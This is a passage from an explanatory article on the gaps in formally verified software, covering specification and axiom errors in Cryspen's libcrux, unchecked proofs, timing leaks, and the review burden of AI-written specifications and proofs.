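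ML-KEM compresses numbers by scaling and rounding them. To divide by N and round to the nearest whole number, a program can add N/2, divide, and drop the remainder. Compression divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. Decompression divides by 2^d, where d is the number of bits in the compressed number, so it should add 2^(d−1), but the specification added 1,664 there too. With d = 4, decompressing 0 gave 1,664/16 = 104 instead of 0. The specification was wrong on every input for four of the five values of d that ML-KEM uses. With d = 11, it was right for more than two-thirds of inputs, although Symbolic Software states that it was wrong on all of them.

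The second error was in the specification of encryption. ML-KEM represents the same mathematical object in two forms, one of which makes multiplication faster. The specification added a result in the fast form to two others in the ordinary form without converting it first. A comment in the Rust code described the step correctly.

The third error was in a proof. A lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in one bit. Somebody had apparently copied it from the one-bit case without changing the 1 to a 12.

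Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports the fourth bug, in the description of how Intel processors multiply. The definition took two numbers, x and y, but returned x × x. Its accompanying axioms about multiplication were true of x × y but not of x × x.

In all four cases the Rust code in use was correct, so trying to prove that it met the two wrong specifications would have failed and exposed the mistakes. The build system accepted those proofs without checking them, so nobody saw them fail. The build system also skipped the false lemma, because its file was on a list of slow files. Symbolic Software found no automated process that ever checked the files on that list, although the project's documentation described the lemma's file as fully verified. Running every proof would still not have exposed the multiplication error, because it was in an axiom, which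 F* accepts without proof.

The two specification errors in HACL* seem to have been more dangerous. Its developers had to change the code as well, which suggests that they had proved wrong code correct against an equally wrong specification, something a verifier cannot detect.

### Cryspen's response

In his account of 12 February 2026, Bhargavan wrote that people had found bugs in unverified parts of libcrux but none so far in the verified code. Symbolic Software replied the same day with the three ML-KEM errors and added the multiplication error a week later, so his statement does not reflect them. He also wrote that every change to the code had to pass verification again before Cryspen accepted it, which is hard to reconcile with a build system that skipped slow proofs by default.

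Cryspen does not appear to have published a reply about the specification errors, but on 4 March it fixed two mistakes that Kobeissi had found in its unverified ML-DSA code and credited him. In June it moved its cryptographic engineering to a new company, CE Labs (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026), and Kobeissi's revised paper uses that name.

The two sides also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked it from submitting more, and then applied the fixes without credit. The last complaint is at least partly wrong, since a libcrux security advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), names Kobeissi as the first to report two of the bugs. Symbolic Software also has a commercial interest, because it has since released a competitor to hpke-rs. But the code is public, so readers can confirm the errors in the specifications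 by checking the arithmetic by hand.

Kobeissi agrees with Bhargavan that verified libraries still need testing and review. They differ over whether Cryspen made clear to its users which parts it had verified.

### What the counts leave out

Three of these investigations give counts that can be sorted by cause:

| Investigation | Unverified code next to the proof | Trusted base | Specification | Proof |
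|---|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distributed systems (Fonseca) | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The trusted base here includes Lean's runtime, the verification tools and the wrong description of Intel's multiplication. The only error in a proof is the false lemma, which went undetected because nobody ran the checker on it. Bugs in a proof assistant's kernel, like those in Lean in July 2026, would also count as failures of the trusted base.

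The table does not show how much safer verification made these systems. Bug counts depend on where people look. If reviewers spend nine-tenths of their time on unverified code, they may find most of the bugs there even if the proofs prevented no bugs. The unverified parts also tend to handle files, networks and different kinds of hardware, where programmers might make more mistakes anyway.

A fair comparison would apply the same search to verified and unverified programs that do the same job. Yang and colleagues came close when they used Csmith to give the same kind of random programs to every compiler. The other compilers had errors in their optimisation passes, while CompCert's verified passes had none that Csmith could find. This is the best available evidence that a proof prevented bugs. Fonseca and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale by reading a year of bug reports from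 unverified distributed systems, where they did find errors in the protocols.

kirancodes reports no such comparison for lean-zip. To learn what its proofs contributed, someone would have to run the same fuzzers for the same time on the original zlib and on an unverified version in Lean. In cryptography, Symbolic Software's *Crucible* (2026) makes a comparison possible, since it runs a common set of tests on 15 implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, including libcrux and Amazon's library. But its tests look for types of bug that people already know about.

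### What an attacker looks for

Honest users would almost never produce a 156-byte archive with a declared size of billions of gigabytes. A gap in the proof that only such a file exposes may do no harm for years in a program that only its owners use, but an attacker can create the file on purpose. The unproved part of a system therefore matters more than its size suggests when the system faces attackers.

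Attackers can also look for effects that the specification does not mention. Suppose a program checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. It always gives the right answer, so a proof of correctness succeeds. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. Someone who can measure the difference needs at most 26 guesses for each letter, or 208 in all, instead of up to 209 billion.

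KyberSlash is a timing flaw that affected several implementations of Kyber, the method on which ML-KEM is based. These implementations divided secret numbers, and on some processors the time a division takes depends on the numbers, so an attacker who measured the time could learn about the secret. According to Bhargavan, his colleagues found the flaw while verifying their own Rust code, so the work of verification can expose problems that the final theorem does not cover.

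Programmers try to prevent timing leaks by writing code that takes the same time to run whatever secret it handles. A compiler may undo this by replacing the code with a faster version that branches on the secret. Bhargavan says that libcrux has this problem too, and that Cryspen does not prove the compiled program free of timing leaks. Attackers who can contribute code can also exploit gaps in the tool that translates Rust into F*. In *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi presents five insecure programs that do this and pass their tests.

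Proofs about cryptographic code also assume that the underlying mathematical problem is hard. In November 2026, Anthropic published new findings about lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Knodel (2026) reports in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a group of cryptographers reviewed the proposed attack and concluded that it would take more computation than known attacks. If the attack had been practical, every proof that a program implements ML-KEM correctly would still have been valid, but the program would no longer have kept anything secret.

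### Extending the proof

One remedy is to extend the proof to more of the system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof about xv6, for example, reaches down to a model of the hardware, so it does not rely on the compiler. Others have verified ML-KEM at that level. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes a proof about assembly code for Intel processors that covers every possible input. Verifying assembly code also keeps a compiler from adding a timing leak after the proof. These proofs do not have to make programs slower. Kostic, Becker and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, report that Amazon's verified ML-KEM runs more than twice as fast on the company's own processors as earlier versions.

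Extending proofs to the code around a verified component would probably help more than extending them to the trusted base beneath it. Of the 31 failures in the table, 21 were in code next to the verified part, such as parsers and wrappers, and only four were in the trusted base. CompCert's developers later extended their proofs in this way by replacing the compiler's unverified parser with a verified one. Such work is also taking less human effort as AI takes over writing proofs. But someone has to decide what a parser should do with a malformed file, and a proof that leaves this out will miss bugs in how the parser handles one.

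### Testing the specification

More proofs do not correct a wrong specification, but running the specification might reveal the error. Decompressing 0 should give 0, and testing that case would have exposed the rounding error in ML-KEM. Multiplying 2 by 3 would have exposed the other error, since the definition gives 4 instead of 6. People often write specifications in a form that a computer cannot run, which makes such tests difficult. Bhargavan says Cryspen is experimenting with specifications written in Rust, which programmers could test like any other code.

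The tests need to come from an independent source. If the same person writes the code, the specification and the tests, one misreading of the standard can end up in all three. Published examples from a standards body help, as does exchanging data with a program that someone else wrote.

Testing can also target the assumptions around a proof. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that tests the places where verified and unverified code meet, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. That is a good result for a method that takes much less work than proof, although they designed the tool after seeing the bugs.

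### Saying what has been proved

Users can allow for a gap in verification if they know about it. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography as in libcrux, but the two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically. The file with the false lemma was listed as fully verified on libcrux's status page but as only partially checked in a comment in the file, and the build system did not check its proofs at all. Having the build system generate the status page would prevent such a mismatch between them.

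Short descriptions can also mislead. The Ethereum Foundation examined a claim of verified correctness for 62 instructions in SP1, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran properly. It concluded that "soundness" would have been more accurate than "correctness", since a sound system may still fail to produce a proof for a true result.

The phrase "checked in Lean" can mislead too. Kevin Buzzard's four questions, from a November 2026 post on his Xena Project blog, cover a theorem and its proof. With software, it also matters whether the running program behaves like the definition in the theorem. Nothing suggests that lean-zip would fail any of Buzzard's questions, yet a 156-byte file could corrupt its memory.

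### When AI writes the specification

Someone also has to read the theorem. F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* describes AI agents writing a verified TLS program with more than 100,000 lines of code and proofs. It warns that agents can produce far more than people can review.

The meaning of the final statement depends on the definitions beneath it, so a reviewer has to read those too. The libcrux axioms about multiplication looked correct on their own, but the mistake was in a definition that the solver was set not to expand. In a large system, the definitions can run to thousands of lines, and a tired reviewer can easily miss one wrong letter.

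This helps explain why Andronick and Klein, who founded the verification company Proofcraft, are wary of AI-written specifications. A developer who has worked out what a program should do usually knows what the specification leaves out, but a developer who receives a finished specification and proof may not. The proof also makes the specification look more trustworthy. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post by people who work on formal methods, also argues against the assumption that formal code cannot be written carelessly.

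Will Wilson, who heads the software-testing company Antithesis, has a similar complaint about proofs in general. Inc. Russia reports that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found further flaws in the code. Wilson sells testing, so he has a reason to emphasise this. Inc. Russia does not say how many flaws there were or whether any were in code that the proofs covered, so we cannot tell whether the proofs failed or established everything they were meant to.
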